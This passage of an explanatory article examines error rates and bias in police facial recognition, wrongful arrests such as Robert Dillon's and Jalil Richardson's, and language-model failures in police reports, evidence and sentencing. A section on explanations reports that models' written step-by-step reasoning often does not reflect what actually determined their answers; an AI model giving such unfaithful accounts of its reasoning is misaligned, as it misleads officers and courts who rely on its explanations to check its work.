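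Age also affects accuracy. In a NIST test with a gallery of 1.6 million, Clearview AI's 2024 algorithm failed to find 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men whose gallery picture had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Recognition was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60.

### An experiment with degraded faces

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, measured how facial recognition performs as pictures get worse. Nobody has real police pictures of the same suspect at every level of blur, so they used an image generator, StyleGAN3, to produce 50,000 artificial faces, and a program called FairFace to label them by race and gender. They drew a gallery of 167 of these faces, roughly in the racial proportions of the US population. Then they ran 167 searches, 83 for faces in the gallery and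 84 for faces that were not. They repeated the procedure 256 times.

The researchers changed the contrast, brightness, motion blur, resolution or head angle of the searched picture, one at a time. At the lowest resolution, they shrank the picture to 1 percent of its size and enlarged it again, which left a few large blocks. They compared faces using ArcFace, a widely used open network. The software returned every gallery face that passed the similarity threshold the network's developers recommended. It also processed pictures in which it could not detect a face, so the worst pictures stayed in the test.

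The network missed more people (false negatives) as the pictures got worse. Blur and low resolution had the largest overall effect on false negatives, while brightness and contrast had less. Turning the head also caused many false negatives but had little effect on false positives. False positives were most common when the picture was close to its original quality. Even then they were rare, and the highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest false negative rate.

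Error rates differed by race and sex. False positives, where the system matches a face to the wrong person, were more common for Black people, especially Black women, and usually least common for white men, though these gaps narrowed as picture quality fell. False negatives, where the system misses a true match, were more common for Asian and Black women, and these gaps widened in poorer pictures.

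Using artificial faces let the researchers change one thing at a time, but it also made the test easier than police work. When the person being searched for was in the gallery, the search picture was an altered copy of their gallery picture. A real burglar's custody photograph might be eight years old, come from another camera and show him with a beard. Real footage also tends to be dark, blurred and taken from above all at once, but the experiment did not combine these conditions. The generator may produce a narrower range of faces than a real population has, and the researchers assumed that FairFace's labels were correct. Only about 5 percent of the faces in the pool were Black.

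The small gallery also helps keep false positives rare. Searching a gallery of millions at the same threshold would create far more chances for a false match, while the chance of missing the culprit would stay the same. The finding that false positives are much rarer than false negatives therefore may not hold for a national database.

Cuellar and colleagues conclude that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even with the worst pictures and for the groups with the most errors. They cite a false positive rate of 0.0001 percent for face recognition on good pictures and 0.1 percent for fingerprint comparison. But the face recognition rate is for a single comparison between two faces, and a police search makes millions. At that rate, which is one in a million, searching a gallery of one million pictures has a 63 percent chance of producing a false match. The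 comparison with fingerprints would be fairer if police already had one suspect and were checking that person's face against one good picture.

### Do poor pictures produce more false matches?

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* is inconsistent about how picture quality affects false positives. Its results show false positives falling as pictures get worse, although it also warns that low contrast or excessive brightness can produce many of them. The discussion says that false positives and false negatives both increase as pictures degrade, but a few paragraphs later it says that false positives are most likely when the picture looks ideal. The results are the better guide to what happened in the experiment. The researchers plausibly suggest that false positives fall because a face in a degraded picture resembles everyone less, so fewer wrong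 faces reach the threshold for a match.

Other researchers have found the opposite. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) cites earlier work in which blur and low resolution significantly increased false identifications. It also suggests that misplaced confidence in searches with security footage contributed to known wrongful arrests.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers count errors. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) looks only at the top result and counts a false identification whenever somebody else outscores the right person. Suppose a burglar's own photograph scores 0.8 against a clear picture of him, and his closest lookalike's scores 0.5. Blur reduces these scores to 0.35 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.6, the search returns nothing, which is a miss but not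 a false match. If the detective has asked for the top candidate whatever the score, the search returns the lookalike. A poor picture is therefore more dangerous when the software returns a set number of candidates regardless of score.

But this cannot explain everything, because some networks give high scores to the wrong people when the picture is bad enough. Grother shows a face of only 32 by 24 pixels that scores highly against a different person's photograph. He also shows that the false match rate at a fixed threshold rises as the head turns away from the camera. This is the same kind of brittleness as when an image classifier gave confident answers for pictures of house numbers, which fit none of its categories. Grother advises keeping such images away from the network.

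ArcFace did not show this pattern as resolution fell, so the effect seems to depend on the algorithm and the kind of damage. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* suggests testing the deployed software on the kind of pictures it will receive, to set a minimum picture quality for police searches.

### Who gets falsely matched

The National Physical Laboratory found large differences between groups when it lowered the Cognitec threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. Searches for white people who were not in the gallery produced a false match 0.04 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the search found only 87 percent of the Black volunteers who were in the gallery, compared with 91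 percent of the white and 98 percent of the Asian volunteers.

A false match mainly harms the person in the gallery, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture, so the make-up of the gallery matters. Grother gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. People match only within their own group, with a false match rate of one in 100,000 in the smaller group and one in ten million in the larger. A thousand searches for people from each group would produce about 200 false matches in the smaller group and eight in the larger, so the smaller group would make up a fifth of the gallery but receive 96 percent of the false matches.

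These differences are not inevitable. Grother observes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that training data are part of the cause. The police had also been using an old version of Cognitec's software. Between 2018 and 2024, the software's false match rate for its worst group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9 to 0.5 percent, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The laboratory also tested an Idemia algorithm chosen for a new national service. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test reports that, at some settings, the algorithm is highly accurate and shows no significant variation between groups.

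People still have to choose those settings. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained when a more accurate version of the database search gave them fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to keep the biased version.

### Live scanning

Live scanning compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The watchlist is usually much smaller than a custody gallery, but the system runs a new search for every face. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats, a false match rate of one in a million and 10,000 visitors a day. The expected number of false alerts is 10,000 × 500 × 0.000001, or five a day.

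Police in Western Australia tried live facial recognition at 43 locations from June to October 2026. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. Police made 122 arrests during the trial. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, quotes the police commissioner as saying that none of the nine people was arrested.

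The police give the error rate as 0.00065 percent, which is nine false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. The errors were 3.1 percent of the alerts, which is still a good result. AAP's *AI-assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people* puts the watchlist at about 8,000 people. If it stayed that size, the system made about 11 billion comparisons, and a false match rate of one in a million would have caused some 11,000 false alerts. Nine false alerts imply a rate of less than one in a billion.

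The police say they used a conservative threshold, so some people on the watchlist probably walked past without an alert. The published totals don't include these misses, so they don't show how often the system recognized people on the watchlist who passed the cameras. Police could measure this by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

Fairness in live scanning depends on the threshold too. When the National Physical Laboratory tested NEC's algorithm, false alerts increased at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56 and became significantly unbalanced between groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Essex Police (2026) compared two studies of another live system, one from Cambridge and one from the National Physical Laboratory. Both found that the system recognised Black men on the watchlist more often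 than any other group, but only the Cambridge study judged the difference statistically significant.

A low rate of false alerts in live scanning is weak evidence that searches of stored pictures are reliable. In live scanning, police choose where to place the cameras and can turn the system off if the light is poor. When an alert sounds, the person is a few metres away, and an officer can ask for a name and check it. A detective with a still from footage of a burglary cannot improve the picture, may be comparing it with millions of faces, and cannot question the person on the spot.

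## How does a wrong alert end in an arrest?

A false match does no harm until somebody acts on it. In the known American cases, several people handled the match before the arrest, and any of them could have prevented it. The case of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, is unusually well documented because he is suing the police.

Most of the detail comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, filed for him in July 2026. A complaint is one side's account. Parts of this one quote police notes and the warrant application, or give names and dates that the police could easily refute. Other parts rest on "information and belief", a legal phrase for things the lawyers believe but cannot yet prove. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026) lists the case only as filed. But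 the central fact is not in doubt, because prosecutors dropped the charges and the State Attorney's Office has since told Action News Jax, a local broadcaster, that facial recognition helped develop the wrong suspect.

### From a restaurant camera to a name

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and the man left. The next morning an employee showed a police officer the security footage. The officer took two photographs with his phone. Dillon's lawyers believe these are pictures of the computer screen rather than stills from a proper copy of the video. The man's face was small, partly in shadow and turned from the camera.

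The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer. O'Connell searched booking photographs and the local sex offender register without success, then sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through facial recognition software. According to O'Connell's notes, the sergeant reported on 15 December that they showed "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away.

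That figure was a similarity score, not a 93 percent chance that Dillon was the man. The ACLU of Florida identifies the software as a statewide system run by the Pinellas County sheriff. In 2022 its gallery held more than 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driving licence photographs, so even a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 38 false matches in an average search. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant did not tell O'Connell how many candidates the search had returned, how the others had scored, or that the pictures were poor. If they are right, O'Connell had a name and a high score but no way to judge how reliable the match was.

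O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon remembers O'Connell saying that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon says he replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The ACLU alleges that O'Connell never recorded the call in his file, so Dillon's memory is the main evidence of what they said.

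The police had other ways to find the culprit. He had collected food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online, which usually requires an account with contact or payment details. If he was a regular customer, he would also have appeared in older footage, perhaps more clearly. Dillon's lawyers believe the police pursued neither lead.

### Why the witness picked the same man

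On 10 January 2024 another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100 percent sure. The ACLU describes no other witness, but according to Action News Jax, the police report describes two witnesses who picked him. The ACLU alleges that the police never showed the girl photographs.

A witness's identification supports the software's match much less than it seems to, because the two are not independent. When the culprit is missing from the gallery, the software's top candidate is an innocent person who looks like the culprit, and a witness who remembers the culprit's face will tend to pick that person because of the same resemblance.

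The other photographs in the line-up can make this worse. They usually show people known to be innocent, called fillers, and the ACLU says that police choose fillers who look like the suspect. Here the suspect, Dillon, was himself only a lookalike of the culprit, so fillers chosen to resemble him probably looked less like the culprit than he did. A witness who sees all six photographs together can also pick the face closest to the one she remembers, and Dillon's could be the closest even though he was not the culprit.

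As a hypothetical example, suppose a witness picks the culprit 60 percent of the time when his photograph is in the line-up. When it isn't, she still picks somebody 60 percent of the time, and if all six people resemble the culprit about equally, each has a 10 percent chance of being picked. She is then six times as likely to pick the suspect if he is guilty as if he is innocent. But if a face search chose the suspect, an innocent suspect may look much more like the culprit than the fillers do. If the witness picks him 40 percent of the time, she is only one and a half times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one.

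In the earlier example of a gallery with a million faces, about a third of the matches were right, so the odds that a matched suspect was the culprit were 1 to 2. If a witness then picks him from an ordinary line-up, the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. If the witness picks him from the line-up with the lookalike, they rise only to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. A detective who treats the second line-up like the first will therefore believe the suspect is probably guilty when he is probably innocent.

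Such a line-up can still be useful, because a witness who knows the culprit well may notice that the lookalike is somebody else. The manager had seen the man several times, so she was better placed to notice than most, but she had been busy that night and more than two months had passed. Her certainty was little reassurance, because Argueta and colleagues found that lookalikes from large galleries tend to make witnesses more confident in a wrong choice. According to the ACLU, Detroit and Indiana now forbid police from arresting someone based only on a face search and a line-up.

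### What the warrant application left out

The day before the line-up, O'Connell had requested licence-plate reader data for Dillon's two vehicles, a check that did not depend on recognising a face. An analyst ran the search on 12 January and found that no reader in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach, had recorded either vehicle from 1 to 3 November.

A search with no hits does not prove anyone innocent, because the readers do not cover every road and Dillon could have travelled in somebody else's car. But it was independent evidence, since a plate reader's errors do not depend on what a car's owner looks like. If the readers would have recorded a visitor's car half the time, the result should have halved the odds that Dillon was guilty. In the invented example, the probability of guilt would have dropped from 43 to 27 percent.

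The case file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, when O'Connell sent a warrant request to the State Attorney's Office. A judge signed the warrant the next day. The application reported the 93 percent match and added that the manager had picked the same man, as though the two findings supported each other. The ACLU alleges that it left out:

- the licence-plate search
- the manager's description of the culprit as a regular customer, and the distance to Dillon's home
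- the phone call, including Dillon's denial and his scar
- the poor quality of the pictures
- the police department's own policy that face-search results are only leads.

The application also allegedly implied that the manager had witnessed the approach to the girl, and described the line-up as sequential although she had seen the six photographs together. The ACLU argues that O'Connell misled the judge knowingly or recklessly, which a court would have to decide. Whether or not he did, a judge who reads only the application cannot correct for evidence missing from it. If the allegations are true, the judge's review added little to O'Connell's own judgement.

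On 26 August a sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife. When the couple protested that Dillon had never been to Jacksonville Beach, the deputy replied that it was not his agency's investigation. Dillon spent the night in jail and pledged his truck to raise bail. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, after his lawyer showed that Dillon had been at work on the day of the incident. That was 59 days after the arrest (the complaint's figure is 69, but its dates are 59 days apart) and ten months after the face search.

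### The police position

The Jacksonville Beach police have declined to comment, except to note that the State Attorney's Office decides whether a warrant goes forward. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face-search hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The original lawsuit also named the Pinellas County sheriff's office, but the amended one does not. That office blames the officer in Dillon's case, saying that search results are never "matches" and that he was wrong to find probable cause solely because Dillon's photograph had come up in a search.

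But O'Connell also had the line-up, so he did not rely solely on the search. His department's policy told officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination" rather than on search results alone, and the ACLU alleges that the policy did not explain what that required. An officer could reasonably have thought that a line-up was enough. A rule against arrests based only on facial recognition would not have prevented this one if a line-up built around the search result counted as separate evidence.

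### More checks in the Richardson case

The case of Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, went through more human checks than Dillon's, and Richardson spent far longer in jail. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park and later learned it was stolen. The seller had shown him a false Georgia identity card. An officer at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for the seller's face, and the software returned Richardson with a score of 85 percent.

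The sheriff's office (JSO) described what happened next in a statement published in Action News Jax's *JSO*. The buyer picked Richardson from a line-up, as did the buyer's brother at a separate time, and a judge signed a warrant. After the arrest, a second judge held a full hearing, where Richardson had a lawyer and the buyer identified him again. The judge found probable cause, and prosecutors reviewed the case and filed charges. The sheriff's office concluded that facial recognition was "certainly not the only tool" behind the case against him.

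That is true, and the sheriff's office told Action News Jax that each of the two witnesses had spent about half an hour with the seller. But both then saw a line-up that included a man the software had chosen because he looked like the seller. With the invented numbers above, two identifications from ordinary line-ups would raise the probability of guilt from one in three to 95 percent, but two identifications of a lookalike would raise it to only 53 percent. In practice the second figure would probably be lower, because a resemblance close enough to mislead one brother may well mislead the other. The identification at the hearing added even less, because the buyer had already chosen Richardson's photograph and may have been recognising him from the photograph rather than from the sale.

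The State Attorney's Office nevertheless told Action News Jax that the 85 percent score and the two identifications were enough for probable cause. In the same report, the sheriff's office called the similarity score "a probability rating" of how alike two faces are. That wording invites people to confuse similarity with the probability of a match, the same confusion that made 93 percent sound nearly certain in Dillon's case.

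Richardson's timesheets showed that he was at work in North Carolina, about 400 miles away, when the seller met the buyer. His lawyer tried for months to present this evidence, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that he was held for 33 days in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, though Richardson has put the Jacksonville stay at about 50. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026. By then he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

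### Bank records and fingerprints

Angela Lipps, who lives in Tennessee, went to jail in July 2025 at the request of Fargo, North Dakota, police investigating bank fraud. After a face search produced her name, a detective compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs and judged that they were the same woman. This check had the same weakness as Dillon's line-up, since any good lookalike would pass it. Bank records placed Lipps in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and she was released on Christmas Eve after more than five months in jail.

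After a live match, an officer can ask the person who they are, but this helps only if the officer believes the answer. In September 2023 the face recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger, a truck driver, to a man the casino had banned. According to Killinger's later lawsuit against the arresting officer, he produced several documents in his own name, and the officer suspected that they were false. The documents were independent of the software, but the officer discounted them because of the match. Staff at the jail then took Killinger's fingerprints, which showed that he was not the banned man. Killinger was held for hours rather than months because the jail routinely made an independent check and accepted the result.

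### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Human review can also catch the error and still fail to stop the police. When Omnilert raised an alert over a student's bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, the school district's security staff checked the alert, saw no weapon and cancelled it, as the principal later explained in a letter to families. The principal had not realised that the alert was cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police arrived, handcuffed the student and searched him.

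The reviewers had done what a human in the loop is supposed to do. The fault was in how the alert was routed, since the principal received it separately from the decision to cancel it. If the software had sent alerts only to the reviewers, and they had passed on only those they confirmed, this one would not have reached the principal. That arrangement would cause some delay when a gun is real.

### At least 15 known cases

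Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 15 people after a face search since 2019, including Dillon and Richardson, according to the ACLU. The ACLU of Florida lists ten states where such arrests have happened, so one careless department cannot be responsible for them all. The ACLU also reports that in more than half of these cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up.

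We cannot work out from the count how often a face search leads to a wrongful arrest, because nobody has national figures for searches or the arrests that follow them. If 50,000 arrests had followed face searches, fifteen errors would be 0.03 percent of them. But if only one error in a hundred had come to light, there would be 1,500 errors, or 3 percent. The count also cannot show whether face searches cause more wrongful arrests than anonymous tips or ordinary witnesses do.

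Many errors are probably never discovered. Dillon and Richardson both lived hundreds of miles from the crime and could prove they had been at work. An innocent man who lives three streets away and was home alone has no such proof, and he may plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail. If he does, the face search will look successful in the records. The known cases are therefore likely to over-represent people with unusually strong alibis.

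Willie Allen Lynch's case shows how hard it can be to settle whether a match was wrong. Jacksonville detectives arrested him in 2015 over a 50-dollar sale of crack cocaine, after a face search of a poor photograph returned a low-confidence match. Lynch maintained that the match was wrong, but he could not get the information he needed to challenge it.

Even the errors that become public can take years to do so. Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, went to jail in June 2021 at the request of police in Maryland, and her case became public only in April 2026. A low number of known errors from the past year or two is therefore weak evidence that police have become more careful. When the State Attorney's Office in Jacksonville looked for cases in which the sheriff's facial recognition had helped lead to the wrong suspect, it named two, Richardson's and Dillon's. In September 2026, *How AI-powered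 bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported what appears to be another, that of a 38-year-old man identified only as "Nick". A judge had already ordered his case expunged, which would have removed it from the public record.

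## How do language models fail in police reports, evidence and sentencing?

A face search gives a detective a list of candidates with scores, but a language model gives her finished prose, such as a witness statement or an evidence summary, usually with no score to show which sentences are doubtful. Language models can be brittle, like image networks, and because of the way they produce text, they can also write false statements that read exactly like true ones.

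### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the tokens of the prompt and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by replacing each score s with exp(s) and dividing by the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens. The software then picks a token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred of these steps.

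Developers train the network on passages from billions of documents. The loss is −ln(p), as for the gun detector, but p is now the probability the network assigned to the actual next token. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions.

This method produces many true statements, because much of what people write is true. But the loss measures only how well the network predicts text. Suppose a draft police report reads "At the club's last match in London, officers made". A number followed by "arrests" is a natural continuation whether or not the match took place, and few reports in the training data would continue with an admission that the writer doesn't know. Thorne explains in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that a language model does not establish whether something is true before producing it. Such invented statements are called hallucinations. Some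 products add search results or case documents to the prompt, which gives the model better material, but the model can still misread them or combine them wrongly.

Small error rates add up over a long document. If a report contains 40 factual statements and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 33 percent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Even at 0.1 percent per statement, about one report in 25 would contain an error.

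### Omissions, wording and explanations

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a summary of an interview might accurately report that a suspect admitted being at the scene but leave out that he called the ambulance. Relins and Birks argue that this makes the accuracy of a language model hard even to define. A gun detector can be checked against whether the picture shows a gun, but two careful officers may disagree about whether a summary gives one fact too much weight or leaves out another that matters.

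The wording of a prompt can also change the answer. Suppose a model must complete the sentence "The appropriate prison term in months is", and the only likely tokens are 12 and 18. If the score for 12 is 0.2 higher than the score for 18, the probability of 12 is 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55 percent. If someone then rewords the case description without changing the facts, and the score for 12 becomes 0.2 lower than the score for 18, that probability falls to 45 percent. A system that always picks the most probable token would now recommend six more months in prison. A system that samples tokens according to their probabilities could give either answer each time it runs the same prompt.

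Asking the model for its reasons does not solve these problems, because it writes the explanation in the same way as the answer. Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by adding an irrelevant hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but the explanation never mentions it, the explanation has left out something that helped determine the answer. Relins and Birks cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues, in which models' written step-by-step reasoning often did not reflect what had determined their answers, and *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful* (2025), which found unfaithful explanations in commercial models under realistic conditions. A sergeant who reads that a model rated a suspect as dangerous "because of two earlier assaults" can therefore check that the assaults happened, but she can't tell from the explanation whether they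 affected the rating.

### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 West Midlands Police advised that Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters should not attend their club's match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November, and the city's Safety Advisory Group agreed to a ban. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, the force cited alleged violence by the club's supporters at earlier matches abroad, including one against West Ham United that never took place.

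The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that his force did not use AI and that the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search", as Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle* reports. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on a language model. Guildford apologised and corrected his evidence in January 2026. He wrote to the chair of the Home Affairs Committee that he had learned the source of the error only while preparing for an official inspection, according to PC Gamer's *uk police apologise to parliament*.

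The invented match was one of several arguments for the ban, so it is hard to know whether the group would have decided differently without it. But it was a serious error in a document meant to justify restricting thousands of people, and anyone with a list of West Ham's fixtures could have caught it in a minute or two. The force took about three months to trace it. A detective who copies a sentence from a newspaper can usually give its date and page, but a sentence from a chatbot can't be traced unless the officer keeps a record of the exchange. Readers of the finished report can't see that it came from a chatbot.

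The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he announced his early retirement the same month, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Brytyjski wymiar sprawiedliwości zmaga się z nowym problemem. Chodzi o AI*. His temporary successor switched off Copilot throughout the force until it had better rules.

Prosecutors have also cited judgments that do not exist. A lawyer for the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, cited one in the High Court while defending the decision to prosecute a boy for rape. Head Topics' *CPS Prosecutor Cites Fictitious AI Case in High Court Rape Trial* reports that she had taken it from an AI-generated answer to an internet search. The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but found that the error had not affected the outcome, and the prosecution could go ahead. The CPS had already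 admitted in July to citing invented cases in an extradition appeal.

### Reports drafted from body-camera audio

Axon's Draft One is the best-known tool for drafting police reports from body-camera audio. Such tools typically transcribe the recording and give the transcript to a language model with instructions for writing a report. The officer then corrects the draft and signs it.

Errors can enter at each of these steps. Mahony's *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software* describes a traffic stop in Utah where a body-worn camera picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the resulting draft report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The model used real words from the recording but treated the film as part of the traffic stop. This error is fairly harmless because no officer would sign a report that contained it.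 If the film had been a crime drama in which somebody shouted "he's got a knife", the error would have looked like an ordinary detail in a police report.

The recording also limits what the draft can contain. An officer may notice that a driver's pupils are dilated or that a child in the back seat is frightened, but the model has no information about it unless somebody mentions it aloud. Many public defenders in Connecticut similarly doubted that a program could match an officer's impressions of a confused and emotional scene.

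Partly because of public defenders' concern, Connecticut's chief state's attorney, Patrick Griffin, imposed a moratorium on AI-drafted criminal reports so that police could test the software and write rules for it. He expects the technology to save money eventually. The public defenders had proposed a law that would have required police to label AI-drafted reports, make officers attest to every page and keep all drafts.

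Keeping the drafts would let researchers measure errors instead of collecting anecdotes. They could compare each draft with the recording to count the model's mistakes, then compare the signed report with the draft to see how many the officer corrected. If 1,000 drafts contained 200 mistakes and 150 remained in the signed reports, the officers would have caught only a quarter of them. Without the drafts, researchers could not tell whether a report was accurate because the model made few mistakes or because the officer corrected them. A study of whether the software saves time would also need to include the minutes officers spend on corrections.

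### The pause in England and Wales

In early June 2026 Alex Murray, head of the national policing centre Police.AI, told the *Financial Times* that he had intervened to stop some uses of commercial AI tools. Accounts differ on how widely his instruction applied. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* describes an order to forces across England and Wales, and Infobae's *Piden a la policía en Inglaterra y Gales que no use la* (2026) describes a general request to officers. But Rzeczpospolita, which also draws on the interview, reports that Murray told "some" forces to stop using AI to turn interview records into statements for court. The narrower version fits better with IBTimes UK's own report that he had stepped in "in some cases".

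Murray's reason was that the models might not be accurate enough. He had similar doubts about using them to prepare the lists of evidence that prosecutors must disclose to the defence. Omissions from these lists are particularly dangerous because a defence lawyer can challenge a false statement she reads, but may never learn about a witness the list leaves out.

He said that technology in criminal justice must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". This is the standard for convicting a defendant, and it does not translate into an error rate for a document with 40 statements. He also said that every force has a policy requiring officers to check everything Copilot produces, but his intervention suggests that such policies are not enough.

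The pause is limited, and Murray still supports using AI to search hours of street footage for a suspect and to find child abuse images, which would spare officers from viewing them. He knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI. Police.AI, the centre that asked forces to slow down, also intends to automate some of the same kind of work. It is developing its own tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national introduction planned for 2027.

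### Misuse by officers

Soon after the interview, Derbyshire Constabulary confirmed that it was investigating one of its officers for perverting the course of justice. The officer allegedly used AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. The force had made no arrests by 15 June, when Police Professional published *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). Thorne adds that several rape convictions are under review, after allegations that the detective told a chatbot to write case paperwork in a way meant to influence charging decisions.

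A separate investigation concerns a second Derbyshire detective. In May 2025, the force authorised Copilot for drafting reports and summarising information, provided officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. According to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), the police watchdog for England and Wales, the detective allegedly entered such data and used AI to create policy decisions, assess risks and justify decisions. HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία* cites a report that the case involves a detective chief inspector's decision logs, which record why investigators took each step and can be examined by defence lawyers. A log written by a model might give good reasons for a decision, but not necessarily the detective's reasons. Both investigations are unfinished, and neither officer has been found to have done anything wrong.

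The allegations in Derbyshire are about how officers used the software, whereas the West Midlands error was a false statement that an officer failed to check. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes the case that shows this difference most clearly, *R v Gibson*, which has already reached the Court of Appeal. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to offences including causing grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade. A police officer uploaded the victim's interview to Copilot and asked for the most powerful victim statement possible, one that would put the offence in a higher category of harm and make a judge weep. The officer said the aim was to get the highest sentence.

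Copilot wrote the statement as the officer had asked, drawing on the interview, and the Court of Appeal thought it read like advocacy. The judge who had sentenced Gibson to 44 months noticed this too and relied on only two facts in the statement, both from the interview: that the attacker wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he would kill her. The Court of Appeal therefore left the sentence unchanged in September 2026, but it called the officer's conduct deplorable and ruled out any use of statements prepared in this way.

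A more accurate model would not have prevented this, and might have made it worse, since a subtler statement would have been harder for the judge to recognise. Testing the model for hallucinations does not address misuse, so controls have to apply to the officer, such as keeping a record of every prompt and requiring officers to disclose when they have used AI.

An officer can also break the rules without meaning to. In October 2026 the IOPC warned police chiefs that staff trying to speed up their work could face misconduct proceedings because they did not know what their force allowed. An officer who believes that Copilot works like a search engine may breach the rules by pasting in a confidential file, and then copy out a false sentence that the model generated.

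### Predicting prison terms

Researchers were training neural networks to predict prison sentences well before chatbots became common. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2019) collected 238,749 criminal cases from published Chinese court records for *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network*. Their network used the prosecution's description of what the defendant had done to predict a prison term of up to 240 months for each charge. It processed the description several times, each time using adjustable "gates" to reduce the influence of words that had little to do with the charge.

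The researchers wanted the training program to treat errors in proportion to the sentence, so they used the difference between logarithms:

δ = |ln(y + 1) − ln(ŷ + 1)|

Here y is the real term in months and ŷ is the predicted term. Predicting 24 months when the judge gave 12 produces a δ of 0.65, and predicting 120 when the judge gave 60 produces 0.68, so predicting double the real term counts about the same for a short sentence as for a long one. For a defendant with several charges, the researchers estimated the total by averaging the longest single term and the sum of all the terms. Two terms of 12 months would give (12 + 24)/2, or 18 months.

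The network did better than the other designs tested, but it was not accurate. It predicted the exact term for 8.9 percent of charges and came within 20 percent of the actual term for 42.6 percent. For the other 57 percent, it was off by more than 20 percent, which is more than a year on a five-year sentence. Its estimates of total sentences were slightly worse.

These figures measure only agreement with the judge. Judges may give different sentences for similar crimes, so a prediction that differs from the real sentence is not always worse. A perfect score would also mean that the network had reproduced whatever prejudices the judges had. The network is tiny by current standards, and a modern language model would probably understand the descriptions better.

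But some causes of error do not depend on the size of the network. Chen and colleagues examined 100 examples and found that some descriptions lacked facts that affect the sentence, such as whether the defendant had recently committed another crime. No model can reliably account for a missing fact. Other errors came from rare circumstances, such as a defendant going too far in defending himself. A person easily understands why he deserves a lighter sentence, but the training data contained few such cases.

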